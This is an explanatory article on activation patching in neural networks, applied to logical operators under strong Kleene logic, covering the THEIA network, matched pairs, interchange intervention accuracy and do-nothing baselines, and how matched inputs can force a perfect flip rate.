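# Activation patching as a test of how a neural network computes a logical operator, and how to repeat the test across operators

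## The question a patching test answers about a logical operator

Activation patching is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs. It is used to find which internal parts of a network produce its answers. An experimenter runs the network on one input, copies an internal value from that run into a run on a second input, and records whether the answer changes. For a logical operator such as AND or OR, the method tests whether a particular internal value carries one of the operator's inputs through to the output.

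### Operators, absorbing values and Unknown

A logical operator takes one or more truth values, its operands, and returns a truth value. A truth table defines the operator by listing its result for every combination of operands. A AND B is True only when both operands are True. A OR B is False only when both are False. "A implies B" is False only when A is True and B is False.

Some operand values determine the result by themselves. If A is False, then A AND B is False whatever B is, so False is the absorbing value of AND. True is the identity value of AND, because True AND B is B. For OR, True is the absorbing value and False is the identity value. This distinction matters for patching because the right answer does not depend on A when B has the absorbing value. In that case, changing A should not change a correct network's answer.

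Strong Kleene logic adds a third value, Unknown. An operator's output is found by replacing each Unknown input with True and with False, in every possible combination. If every combination gives the same result, that is the output. Otherwise, the output is Unknown. False AND Unknown is therefore False, while True AND Unknown is Unknown. The database language SQL treats missing entries in much the same way.

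| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | False | False |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | True | Unknown | True |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What there is to patch

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them in stages called layers. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The list of numbers at a given point in that pass is an activation vector, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. An experimenter can read any of these numbers during a pass, or overwrite them and let the rest of the computation continue with the new values.

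In *THEIA*, Li (2026) trained a small network on strong Kleene logic that is well suited to this test. It has 2.75 million parameters and four modules, which Li calls engines. A typical question is whether a + b is greater than d, OR a + b belongs to a set S. The Arithmetic Engine turns a and b into a vector of 128 numbers representing their sum. The Order Engine combines that vector with d to produce a vector for the first operand, and the Set Engine combines it with S to produce a vector for the second. The Logic Engine receives those two vectors and the operator, and an output stage turns its result into True, False or Unknown. In each of five training runs, the network got every one of the 39 truth-table entries for AND, OR, implication, equivalence and negation right more than 99% of the time.

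Language models don't have such labelled parts. Nearly all of them are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token gets a vector, which each layer updates. The successive states of that vector at one token position make up the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, and each head computes its own weights for how much one position reads from the others. Nobody assigned "operand A" a location in a model like this, so an experimenter has to look for one.

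### Why decoding a truth value is not enough

The obvious way to look for an operand in a network's activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained separately to predict some property of the input from an activation vector. If a probe can predict operand A from a vector, then the vector contains information about A, but this doesn't show that the network uses that vector to get A to the output.

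Li's results show that a probe can score well above chance on a vector that serves another purpose. A linear probe recovered the truth value of the order comparison from the Order Engine's output essentially every time. A probe on the Set Engine's output recovered the same truth value 58% of the time, against 33% for a blind guess among three values, even though the Set Engine never receives d, the number on the other side of the comparison. Li attributes this to both engines starting from the same arithmetic result, since the value of a + b gives some information about whether a + b exceeds d.

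Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role. This proves that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) raises a further problem. The probe is itself a trained model, so it is hard to separate what the network had learned from what the probe learned during its own training.

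Li calls the probing results "descriptive" and notes that they leave open whether the Logic Engine uses the Order Engine's vector. The Logic Engine might instead reach its decision through a shortcut, from the arithmetic result or from the markers that flag an input as Unknown. The vector would then be redundant, however well a probe could read it. Testing this requires changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes.

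### One patch, in three passes

Two toy networks can both compute A OR B, with False coded as 0 and True as 1. Each has a hidden unit h that copies A. In the first network, the output is True when h + B is at least 1, so A reaches the output only through h. In the second, the output is True when A + B is at least 1, and h has no effect because the output unit receives A directly from the input and gives h no weight. The two networks have identical truth tables, and a probe on h would decode A perfectly in both.

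A patch takes three forward passes:

1. The base run uses A = False, B = False. Here h is 0 and both networks answer False.
2. The source run uses A = True, B = False. Here h is 1 and both networks answer True. The experimenter saves the value of h.
3. The patched run uses the base input again, with h overwritten by the saved 1. Everything after h is computed afresh.

| Pass | A | B | h | Answer, A travels through h | Answer, A travels around h |
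|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | False | False | 0 | False | False |
| Source | True | False | 1 | True | True |
| Patched | False | False | 1 | True | False |

The two networks differ only in the last row. In the first, h is a mediator, an internal variable through which a change in the input affects the output. In the second, the direct connection from A is a bypass, a route from input to output that avoids the patched site.

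A network can have both a route through h and a direct connection that bypasses it. If the output is True when h + A + B is at least 1, the patch above still flips the answer to True. The reverse patch, which puts h = 0 into the run where A is True, doesn't change the answer because the direct connection keeps it True. A single flip therefore shows that a route works, but not that it is the only one.

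B was set to False because, if it were True in both runs, the base, source, and patched answers would all be True in all of these networks. Li excludes such cases from the patching test for this reason, calling the test "ill-posed" when the other operand absorbs.

A single patch is weak evidence, so experimenters run patches on many matched pairs. A matched pair is a base input and a source input that differ only in the factor under test, here the value of A. The pair is eligible if the unpatched network answers both inputs correctly; otherwise, a changed answer could reflect an error the network makes even without the patch. The flip rate is the share of eligible pairs for which the patch changes the base answer to the predicted one.

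In Li's version, the base run computes True OR False and the source run computes Unknown OR False. Li copied the Order Engine's vector from the source run into the base run. If the network relied on a shortcut, the answer should have stayed True. It changed to Unknown on all 986 eligible pairs in one trained network, and on all 4,898 across the five trained networks. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the paired inputs had in common, because the network's design gives the operand few other routes to the output.

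The procedure is the same in a language model. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which their model completes with "Rome". They take the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model then predicts "Paris". Researchers usually repeat this over many layers and positions because they do not know beforehand where the relevant information is.

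What a patch tests depends on how the source differs from the base. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an English base prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that represent the landmark, while patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum locates the parts that represent the language. With logical operators, a source run that changes only A tests the route that carries that operand. A source run that swaps AND for OR tests the route that carries the operator's identity, and the same site could pass one test and fail the other.

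### Where the method comes from

The logic of patching is older than its use on neural networks. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considered a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, Pearl imagined withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. Any change in their condition is then due to the aspirin. In patching terms, the untreated patient is the base run, the treated patient is the source run, and the aspirin is the patched activation.

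With people this is mostly a thought experiment, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, starting from the same state. But Vig and colleagues note that one can run a network on any input, as often as one likes, with any internal value changed. They applied Pearl's analysis to language models, chiefly GPT-2, to study gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 3% to "he" and about 22% to "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were about 32% and 2%. The researchers then kept "nurse" in the text and gave individual neurons the values they would have had for "man", to see which ones changed the pronoun probabilities. In a companion experiment on attention, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

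*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied negation in BERT, an earlier language model. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance", so a correct reasoner must work out how two words are related and then reverse the relation if "not" is present. Probes gave results consistent with BERT doing this. Stronger evidence came from swapping internal representations between inputs, which showed that BERT behaved like this two-step procedure on large subsets of the test sentences.

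The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues turned the swap, by then called an interchange intervention, into a general method. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, with the hypothesis that it first computes x + y at some internal location. The test runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the value at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Neither input produces 12 by itself (the sums are 6 and 15), so the network is unlikely to output 12 by accident. Comparing the network with a hypothesised algorithm over many such swaps gives a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

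The two lines of work have since merged, but the terminology is not yet fully standard. Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis among the other names for patching. They call the base run the "destination", while Lincroft and colleagues call it the "target". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise the field by the kind of mediator each study picks, from single neurons to entire layers.

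### Two claims that need separate evidence

A high flip rate supports only the claim that the patched site mediates the tested operator on the tested inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't show how a network behaves on other inputs. Li's OR result covers changes in the first operand from True to Unknown while the second operand is False. It doesn't show what would happen with a change from True to False, or with a patch to the Set Engine's vector.

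The claim that the same mechanism serves other operators is separate and broader. Li repeated the patch on AND, with True AND True as the base and Unknown AND True as the source, and the answer flipped on all 4,719 pairs. So the Order Engine's vector carries its operand to the output under both operators. But the Logic Engine could still use entirely separate computations for AND and OR that start from the same vector, and the flip counts would be the same.

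The choice of operators also affects whether the test can distinguish an operand from the answer. "A OR False" and "A AND True" both equal A, so a site that flips the output of both when patched could carry either the operand or the answer. Implication distinguishes the two because "A implies False" has the opposite value to A. Suppose the source run is "True OR False" and the base run is "False implies False", both of which give True. If the patched site carries the operand in a form that implication can use, the patched run becomes "True implies False" and the output changes to False. If the site carries the answer, the output stays True.

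## Working out in advance which patches should change the answer

In the implication example, the truth table gave both predictions before anyone ran a patch. An experimenter can work out such predictions for every patch on every operator. Doing this first is useful because operators differ widely in how often changing one operand changes the answer, so the same flip rate can be perfect for one operator and poor for another. It is also useful because a patch with no effect can agree with most of the predictions.

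### The hypothesis as a small causal model

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from the others. A model of a logical operator needs four variables: operand A, operand B, the operator, and the verdict, which is the output truth value. The input sets A, B and the operator, and the rule for the verdict is the operator's truth table.

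Testing this model on a network requires an alignment, which assigns each variable a part of the network. In Li's network, the alignment assigns A the Order Engine's vector, B the Set Engine's vector, and the verdict the final answer. Different variables' parts can't overlap, and the hypothesis leaves out any part not assigned to a variable.

The alignment must also assign a truth value to each activation vector. Geiger and colleagues take this value from the input, without decoding the vector's numbers, so a vector that arises on an input where A is Unknown counts as "A is Unknown". But if two inputs with different values of A produce the same vector, that vector can't stand for A, and the alignment fails before any patching starts.

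To predict the result of a patch, the experimenter makes the same replacement in the causal model. They take A from the source, keep B and the operator from the base, and look up the verdict.

Geiger and colleagues work through a task whose last step is IFF ("if and only if", the equivalence operator), which is True when its two operands have the same truth value. The input is four shapes. Operand A is "the first two shapes are the same" and operand B is "the last two shapes are the same".

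- The base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. A is True and B is False, so the answer is False.
- The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. A is False and B is True, so the answer is again False.
- Putting the source's A into the base gives False IFF False, which is True.

The researchers built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, aligned four neurons with A and another four with B, and used a program to check that every possible patch gave the predicted result. Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, which makes 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 base-source pairs for each operand.

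A site that fails the test for A may still carry another quantity, so it helps to write down the alternatives too. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) did this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, for a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). Each expression has two truth values, a choice of AND or OR, and three places where a NOT may appear, which makes 64 inputs. They wrote a separate causal model for each quantity a site might hold, including the raw operand, the operand after its own NOT, the operator, and the final answer. All of these models give the right answer on all 64 inputs and differ only in what they predict when the site is patched.

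The same approach works for a plain expression with two operands. For each base-source pair in the table below, the patch changes the answer under only one of four hypotheses about the site.

| Base | Source | Site carries A | Site carries B | Site carries the operator | Site carries the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True AND True = True | False OR True = True | False | True | True | True |
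| True AND True = True | True OR False = True | True | False | True | True |
| True AND False = False | False OR False = False | False | False | True | False |
| False AND False = False | True OR True = True | False | False | False | True |

None of these is a matched pair, because the base and source differ in at least two respects. Those differences make it possible to distinguish the hypotheses with only a few patches. In the top three rows, the base and source also have the same answer, so if a patch changes the answer, the new answer can't have been copied from the source.

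### The score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches on which the network and the causal model agree:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ N(b, s) = H(b, s) ]

The sum runs over n base-source pairs (b, s). N(b, s) is the network's answer on the base after the patch from the source, and H(b, s) is the causal model's answer after the corresponding replacement. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

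Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that this formula uses only the causal model's final answer, not the variables and rules that produce it. A table of predicted answers is therefore enough to run the test, and two hypotheses with identical tables get identical scores even if their variables and rules differ.

Muratore and Mathis write some of their predictions with a gate, a yes-or-no value recording whether the patched variable matters for a given base. The base should take on the source's answer for that variable if the gate is open, and keep its own answer if it is closed. For an operator, B sets the gate on A. Under AND, the gate is open when B is True, and the verdict then equals A. Implication needs a full table instead, because its verdict is the opposite of A when B is False.

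IIA counts a correct prediction of no change the same as a correct flip. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Similarly, if the source often has the same value of A as the base, many of the successes show only that the network can do the task.

### How often a change in A matters

With two truth values, one can read the predictions from the truth tables. We also include XOR ("exclusive or") here, which is True when exactly one operand is True. Let p be the share of base inputs on which B is True, and suppose every source input has the opposite value of A from its base input.

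| Operator | Changing A changes the verdict | Expected flip rate | Flip rate if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | only if B is True | p | 90% |
| OR | only if B is False | 1 − p | 10% |
| A implies B | only if B is False | 1 − p | 10% |
| XOR | always | 1 | 100% |
| IFF | always | 1 | 100% |

These rates assume a perfect result, where the site carries A and nothing bypasses it. Suppose an experimenter uses data with p = 0.9 and finds flip rates of 72% on AND and 10% on OR. The expected rates are 90% and 10%, so patching worked on every OR pair where it should have, but failed on a fifth of such AND pairs, even though the raw rates make the site look far more important for AND. To compare operators, the experimenter has to divide each raw rate by its expected value, or count only the pairs on which the truth table predicts a flip.

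Implication isn't symmetric, so a test of the second operand needs its own predictions. Changing B in "A implies B" changes the answer only if A is True.

The comparison also has to be made pair by pair. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, calculates the largest average effect that setting one input of a logic gate can have on its output. For OR the result is 1 − p, the same as the expected flip rate. For XOR it is |1 − 2p|, which is zero when B is True half the time, even though every change of A flips the output. Half of those flips go from False to True and half from True to False, so they cancel in the average. An experimenter who compared only the average output before and after patching would conclude that A has no influence on XOR.

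### The score of a patch that does nothing

If a patch has no effect, perhaps because the site is irrelevant or because a bug stops the new value from being written, the network gives its ordinary answer to the base. That answer is correct on eligible pairs, so it matches the causal model whenever the causal model predicts no change.

If the operands are independent and each is True half the time, a randomly drawn source has a different A from the base in half the pairs. Under AND, that difference changes the answer only when B is True, which is the case in half of those pairs. By the truth table, then, the answer should change in a quarter of all pairs, and the do-nothing patch scores 75%. The figures are the same for OR and implication. Under XOR and IFF, every difference in A changes the answer, so the do-nothing patch scores 50%.

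If B is independent of A, the do-nothing score is in general 1 − d × f, where d is the share of pairs on which A differs and f is the expected flip rate on those pairs. If B is True 90% of the time and d is still one half, a patch with no effect scores 95% on OR.

| Sources used | AND, OR, implication | XOR, IFF |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 75% | 50% |
| Only those with a different A | 50% | 0% |
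| Only those with a predicted flip | 0% | 0% |

The table assumes p = 0.5. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% means that the hypothesis is mostly right or whether it could be completely misleading. The answer depends partly on the operator. On AND with random sources, 70% is lower than the score from leaving the network unpatched, while on XOR it is 20 points higher.

A broken network can reach the same scores. With random sources, the predicted verdict under AND is False three times in four, so a patch that made the network always answer False would also score 75%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Interpretability at Scale* when they used training to search for useful patching directions in a language model with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The best result was 69%, against 66% for always giving the most common answer.

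Their main experiment, which shows how to use a baseline, tested whether Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, handles a price check as an AND. The prompt instructs the model to answer "Yes" only if an amount lies between two bounds. The hypothesis is that the model works out "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound" separately and then joins them. Replacing the trained directions with random ones gave an IIA of about 50% for this hypothesis. Random directions gave about 60% for two rival hypotheses, which the researchers attributed to how often the intervention should have changed the answer. The best trained scores were 86% for the AND hypothesis and 70% and 72% for the rivals, on a task the model gets right 85% of the time. The AND hypothesis therefore scored about 36 points above its random baseline, while the better rival scored only about 12 points above its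 own. These baselines differ from the 75% worked out above because a baseline depends on the network and on the pairs sampled, so an experimenter should compute it from the dataset in use.

Another remedy is to score the predicted changes and non-changes separately. *RAVEL* (2024) does this and averages the two scores in its benchmark, which tests whether a method can isolate one fact about an entity such as a city. A patch with no effect scores 0% on the changes and 100% on the non-changes, so it averages 50% regardless of how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

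Prompts whose answers should stay the same also help detect patches that copy too much. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, includes a test in which the patch should change a city's country but not its continent or language. Half the prompts ask about the country and half ask about the other two. Copying the whole activation vector from another city scored around 50% or below. A patch that transferred every fact about the new city would also score about 50%, because it would pass the country prompts and fail the rest.

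### Adding Unknown

Strong Kleene logic gives A three possible values, so there are six ways to change it. Li's patches all changed A from True to Unknown. The truth tables predict the following for that change:

- Under OR, the verdict changes if B is False or Unknown. It goes from True to Unknown in both cases.
- Under AND, it changes only if B is True. If B is Unknown, the verdict was already Unknown.
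- Under "A implies B", it changes only if B is False, and it goes from False to Unknown.
- Under IFF, it changes if B is True or False. If B is Unknown, the verdict is Unknown throughout.

When A is True and B is Unknown, changing A to Unknown changes the answer for OR but not for AND. True is the absorbing value of OR, so "True OR Unknown" is True because of A alone, and it becomes Unknown when A does. "True AND Unknown" is already Unknown and stays Unknown.

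Six changes of A, three values of B and four operators make 72 cases. Reversing a patch doesn't affect whether the verdict changes, so a table with three rows, one for each pair of A values, covers all of them. Each entry lists the values of B for which the verdict changes.

| A changes between | AND | OR | A implies B | IFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and False | True, Unknown | False, Unknown | False, Unknown | True, False |
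| True and Unknown | True | False, Unknown | False | True, False |
| False and Unknown | True, Unknown | False | False, Unknown | True, False |

According to the truth tables, the verdict should change in 42 of the 72 cells: 10 each for AND, OR and implication, and 12 for IFF. It should stay the same in the other 30, so a patch with no effect would score 42% on a dataset that used every cell equally often.

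Li's two experiments change A from True to Unknown in "True OR False" and "True AND True", which covers 2 of the 72 cells. The same change should flip the answer in four more cells: OR with B Unknown, implication with B False, and IFF with B True or False. The network is accurate enough on every truth-table entry to run the full grid. Testing the second operand would take another 72 cells, and the predictions would be the same with the operands swapped, except under implication.

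With three truth values, a prediction must specify what the answer changes to, as well as whether it changes. If A changes from True to False in "True OR Unknown", the answer should change from True to Unknown. A network that answers False fails the test, even though its answer changed.

### When an unchanged answer counts as evidence

In 24 of the 30 no-change cells, the answer should stay the same because of absorption or because the verdict is Unknown either way under IFF. In the other 6, B is Unknown and the verdict is Unknown for both values of A. A patch that has no effect passes all 30, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself. Li left out the absorbing cells for this reason, but those cells can help determine what a working patch transfers.

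Suppose an experimenter runs "Unknown OR False", whose answer is Unknown, saves the activation at some site, and patches it into three base runs. A is True in all three, so the answer to each is True before patching.

| What the patch does | True OR False | True OR Unknown | True OR True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces operand A with Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| Nothing | True | True | True |
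| Makes the network answer Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The flips in the first two base runs show that the patch has an effect. They don't show that the site carries an operand, because a vector that pushed the network towards Unknown regardless of B would also produce them. The absorbing cell, "True OR True", rules out that explanation if the answer stays True. This unchanged answer is evidence only if the same patch has flipped the answer in other runs, because a patch with no effect would also leave it at True.

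The experimenter needs to use the same saved vector each time. If they took a fresh source for the absorbing cell, "Unknown OR True", the source's answer would be True. Patching a site that carried the verdict would then also leave the base's answer unchanged, so the test would no longer separate the verdict from the operand.

The other operators need different controls. For AND, B should be False in the control, because "True AND False" should stay False when A becomes Unknown. For implication, B should be True, because the answer is then True whatever A is. IFF has no such control. If A becomes Unknown, the answer should be Unknown whatever B is, so this patch can't show whether the saved vector carries the value of A or just pushes the answer towards Unknown. Patching in True is a better test for IFF. If A is False in the base, the patch should change "False IFF True" from False to True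 and "False IFF False" from True to False, and a vector that only pushes towards one answer couldn't do both.

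## Matching the inputs two runs share, and what a perfect flip rate then shows

A truth table predicts the effect of a patch only if the experimenter knows the value of both operands in both runs. Matched pairs also keep the rest of the two inputs the same. In the THEIA experiment, Li matched the runs so closely that the inputs to the Logic Engine differed only in the vector Li patched. All 9,617 patches (4,898 for OR and 4,719 for AND) changed the answer as predicted. But the matching guaranteed this outcome, so the perfect flip rate is weak evidence about how the network works.

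### How THEIA reaches an answer

Li describes the network with four equations:

1. c = ArithEngine(a, b, ⊕)
2. v_ord = OrderEngine(Bridge₁(c) + c, d, R)
3. v_set = SetEngine(Bridge₂(c) + c, S)
4. answer = OutHead(LogicEngine(v_ord, v_set, ⊙))

Here a, b and d are whole numbers from 0 to 20, and S is a set of such numbers. ⊕ is an arithmetic operation such as addition, R is a relation such as "greater than", and ⊙ is the logical operator. The vector c represents the result of the arithmetic. Each bridge is a small trained layer that adapts c for the next engine. The "+ c" adds the original vector back (a residual connection). The output stage, OutHead, has one reference vector each for True, False and Unknown, and picks the one closest to its input.

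Any of a, b, d and S can be Unknown, and each had a 15% chance of being Unknown in training. The engines share no parameters and pass information to each other only as the equations specify. So d can affect the answer only through v_ord, and S only through v_set, while c feeds into both.

### Building a matched pair

Li's recipe for an OR pair starts with a, b and an arithmetic operation, which fix c. It then picks a set that doesn't contain c, so the second operand is False. In the base run, d is c − 1 (or 0 if c is 0) and the relation is "greater than or equal to", so the first operand is True. The source run is the same except that d is Unknown. With a = 7 and b = 5, for example, the recipe could produce this pair:

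| | Base run | Source run |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| d | 11 | Unknown |
| First operand: a + b ≥ d | True | Unknown |
| S | {3, 8} | {3, 8} |
| Second operand: a + b is in S | False | False |
| First OR second | True | Unknown |

Only the Order Engine reads d, so the two runs should have the same c, v_set and both bridge outputs. Li compared the two copies of v_set byte by byte and found them identical on all 986 eligible OR pairs in one trained network and all 4,719 eligible AND pairs across the five networks. The AND pairs are built the same way as the OR pairs, except that the set contains c, so the second operand is True.

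Li built 1,000 OR pairs for the first network. Its output was correct for all 1,000 base inputs and 986 of the source inputs, which left 986 eligible pairs. After Li patched v_ord, no answer stayed True or became False.

### Two ways to build the wrong pair

Earlier versions of Li's accuracy tests contained two mistakes in how they built inputs. Both are easy to repeat in a patching experiment, and neither causes an error message.

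One mistake was to make the first operand Unknown by marking a as Unknown. This makes the comparison with d Unknown, but it also makes c Unknown, so the second operand, whether c is in S, becomes Unknown too. An input meant to be "Unknown OR False" becomes "Unknown OR Unknown". The correct answer is Unknown in both cases, so checking the network's answer wouldn't reveal the problem. But when the intended input is "Unknown OR True", the correct answer changes from True to Unknown, and a network that correctly answers Unknown appears to be wrong. Li fixed this by marking d as Unknown instead, since d doesn't affect the second operand.

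The other mistake was Li's use of "greater than" as the relation, with the same rule for choosing d. When c is 0, the rule sets d to 0 as well, and 0 isn't greater than 0, so the operand is False when it should be True. About 5% of samples had c = 0, for instance because the operation was subtraction and a equalled b. Changing the relation to "greater than or equal to" fixed this.

In a patching experiment, requiring the network to answer both inputs correctly would hide the second mistake. The base input would actually be "False OR False", so the network would correctly answer False, but the experimenter would expect True and discard the pair as a network error. The flip rate among the remaining pairs would look normal.

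It is safer to work out each operand's truth value from the finished input and reject the pair if any value differs from the intended one. Comparing v_set between the runs would also catch the first mistake, because an Unknown c changes v_set.

### Why every eligible pair had to flip

The patched run and the source run both end with the Logic Engine and the output stage:

- Patched run: OutHead(LogicEngine(v_ord from the source, v_set from the base, OR))
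- Source run: OutHead(LogicEngine(v_ord from the source, v_set from the source, OR))

The byte check shows that the two copies of v_set are identical, so both runs put the same three inputs through the same computation and must give the same answer. Li kept only pairs where the network output Unknown for the source and True for the base. The patch therefore has to change True to Unknown on every pair Li kept.

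This argument doesn't depend on what the network learned. The vector v_ord could be arbitrary numbers that the Logic Engine looks up in a memorised table, and the flip rate would still be 100%. An untrained network would also score 100% on any pairs it happened to get right.

The argument depends on Equation 4 listing every input to the Logic Engine, and the rest of the paper supports this. A table of each engine's inputs lists the Order output, the Set output and the operator for the Logic Engine, and Li's formula for the patched run has the same three. The architecture diagram has dashed arrows for a "residual bypass", but the only residual connections in the equations are the two "+ c" terms, which lead into the Order and Set Engines.

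Li retrained one of the networks and repeated the OR test on it. The number of eligible pairs rose from 986 to 992, and the flip rate stayed at 100%. This fits the argument, because retraining can change which inputs the network gets right but not what happens on the eligible pairs. Li also states in advance that the paper's claim would be weakened if patching failed to flip the answer on a non-trivial fraction of pairs, but that couldn't have happened with these pairs and this network.

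If Li had kept the 14 pairs with a wrong source answer, the patched runs would have repeated those wrong answers. The flip rate would have been 98.6%, which is just the network's accuracy on the source inputs.

The two inputs differ only in d, and d reaches the Logic Engine only through v_ord. If the Logic Engine did not use v_ord, the network would give both inputs the same answer, and no pair would be eligible. The network's correct answers on 986 pairs therefore prove, without any patching, that v_ord carries the difference between True and Unknown.

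### Which shortcuts the pairs could have exposed

The equations contain no direct connection from c or the Unknown markers to the Logic Engine, which is the shortcut Li wanted to rule out. Most networks do have extra routes, though, so it matters what the test would show in a network with this shortcut.

| Extra connection into the Logic Engine | Value in the two runs | Could the patch fail to flip the answer? |
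|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic vector c | Same | No |
| The Unknown markers for a, b and S | Same | No |
| The Unknown marker for d | Different | Yes |

Suppose the Logic Engine also received c. The patched run would use c from the base, which is the same in the source, so it would still repeat the source run. The network might rely heavily on c alongside v_ord, and the test would not detect this. The network couldn't rely on c alone, because then it would give the same answer for the base and the source.

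In the patched run, by contrast, the marker for d would still show that d is known, although v_ord would come from an input where d is Unknown. A network that relied on the marker would keep outputting True, so the patch could detect this shortcut.

Li accepts part of this limitation. The paper describes the experiment as "tightly controlled by construction" and treats the result as a precondition for interpreting a pattern in the probe results, not as independent proof of where the final answer forms. Probes on each engine's output could tell whether any input was Unknown, with accuracy from 80.0% at the Arithmetic Engine to 99.7% at the Logic Engine, against about 52% for always guessing the more common case. Probes for the final answer reached only 61%, 67% and 70% on the first three engines, then 99.9% on the Logic Engine. Li interprets this pattern to mean that the network passes uncertainty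 along from the start but settles the answer at the end. That interpretation requires the Logic Engine to use the vectors that the other engines send it.

Li is less cautious in the abstract of the workshop version, writing that patching "rules out residual shortcuts on matched non-absorbent cases". THEIA has no such shortcut because of Equation 4, but patching would have given the same 100% flip rate if there had been a shortcut from c.

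The phrase "non-absorbent cases" refers to the pairs left after Li excluded absorbing pairs, whose answers can't flip. The remaining pairs have the opposite problem, since their answers flip whether or not a shortcut from c exists. For the absorbing cases, Li suggests measuring how much the output shifts when v_ord changes slightly. In THEIA this would show how sensitive the Logic Engine is to v_ord, but it couldn't reveal a second route from d because THEIA has none.

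### The general condition

The same reasoning applies to any network. Let m be the activation at the patched site, let r be everything else that the later computation receives, and let F be that later computation. The three runs are then:

- Base: F(m_base, r_base)
- Source: F(m_source, r_source)
- Patched: F(m_source, r_base)

If r is the same in the base and the source, the patched run is identical to the source run. A patch can therefore be informative only if a live bypass differs between the two runs. A bypass is live if it connects to the output, whether or not the network learned to use it. In the toy networks that compute A OR B with a hidden unit h, the direct connection from A carried False in the base run and True in the source run. Because of that difference, the patch could fail, and it did in the network where A bypasses h.

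Before interpreting a result, the experimenter can compare the network's scores for all possible answers in the patched run with those in the source run. If the scores match exactly on every pair, the patch may only have rerun the source.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) defines two quantities that make the comparison easier. T is how far the answer score moves when the experimenter switches the whole input from base to source, and G is how far it moves when they patch one site. If no live bypass differs, G must equal T. If G equals T even though a live bypass differs, that difference doesn't matter on those pairs.

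### The same problem in transformers

In a transformer, the residual stream at all token positions after a given layer contains everything that the later layers use. If all of it is copied from the source run, the patched run must produce the source's answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls patching every position "uninformative" for this reason, and patches the residual stream only at the last position before the model's choice.

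Patching a single position can also guarantee the result. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, a model computes its next word from the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. Replacing that one vector with the source run's therefore produces the source's answer, even if every other position keeps its activations from the base run.

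The guarantee also applies at the network's input, to the words that differ between the prompts. Researchers often build matched prompts by replacing one word with another of the same kind, which is called symmetric token replacement. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), for instance, replaces a single noun, verb or adjective. Patching the replaced word before the first layer just turns the base prompt into the source prompt.

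The table shows which results are certain for a matched pair of prompts if the prompts are the same length, the words that differ come before the last position, and the model answers both prompts correctly.

| Patched positions | Before the first layer | After the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| The words that differ | Answer flips | Answer stays the same |
| The last position | Answer stays the same | Answer flips |
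| All positions | Answer flips | Answer flips |

The effects of patching at the first and last layers are fixed in advance, so the useful information is where the effect changes between them, which depends on the model. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses prompts that differ only in their instruction, patches the instruction's tokens at each layer, and looks for the layer where the flip rate changes abruptly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) patches the last position and finds that the source's answer never transfers in the early layers, while the effect on that answer's score rises sharply in the upper layers.

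*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows how a broad patch can hide this information. The experiment swaps a name in the prompt, which lowers a model's accuracy from 90.3% to 26.6% on 320 items, and then copies in states from the original run. Copying the states of the name tokens restores 93% of the lost score margin at layer 12, 56% at layer 16 and nothing at layer 24. By then the information has moved to separate marker tokens. Copying the states of names, markers and descriptions together restores at least 86% at every layer, so the broader patch doesn't reveal the move.

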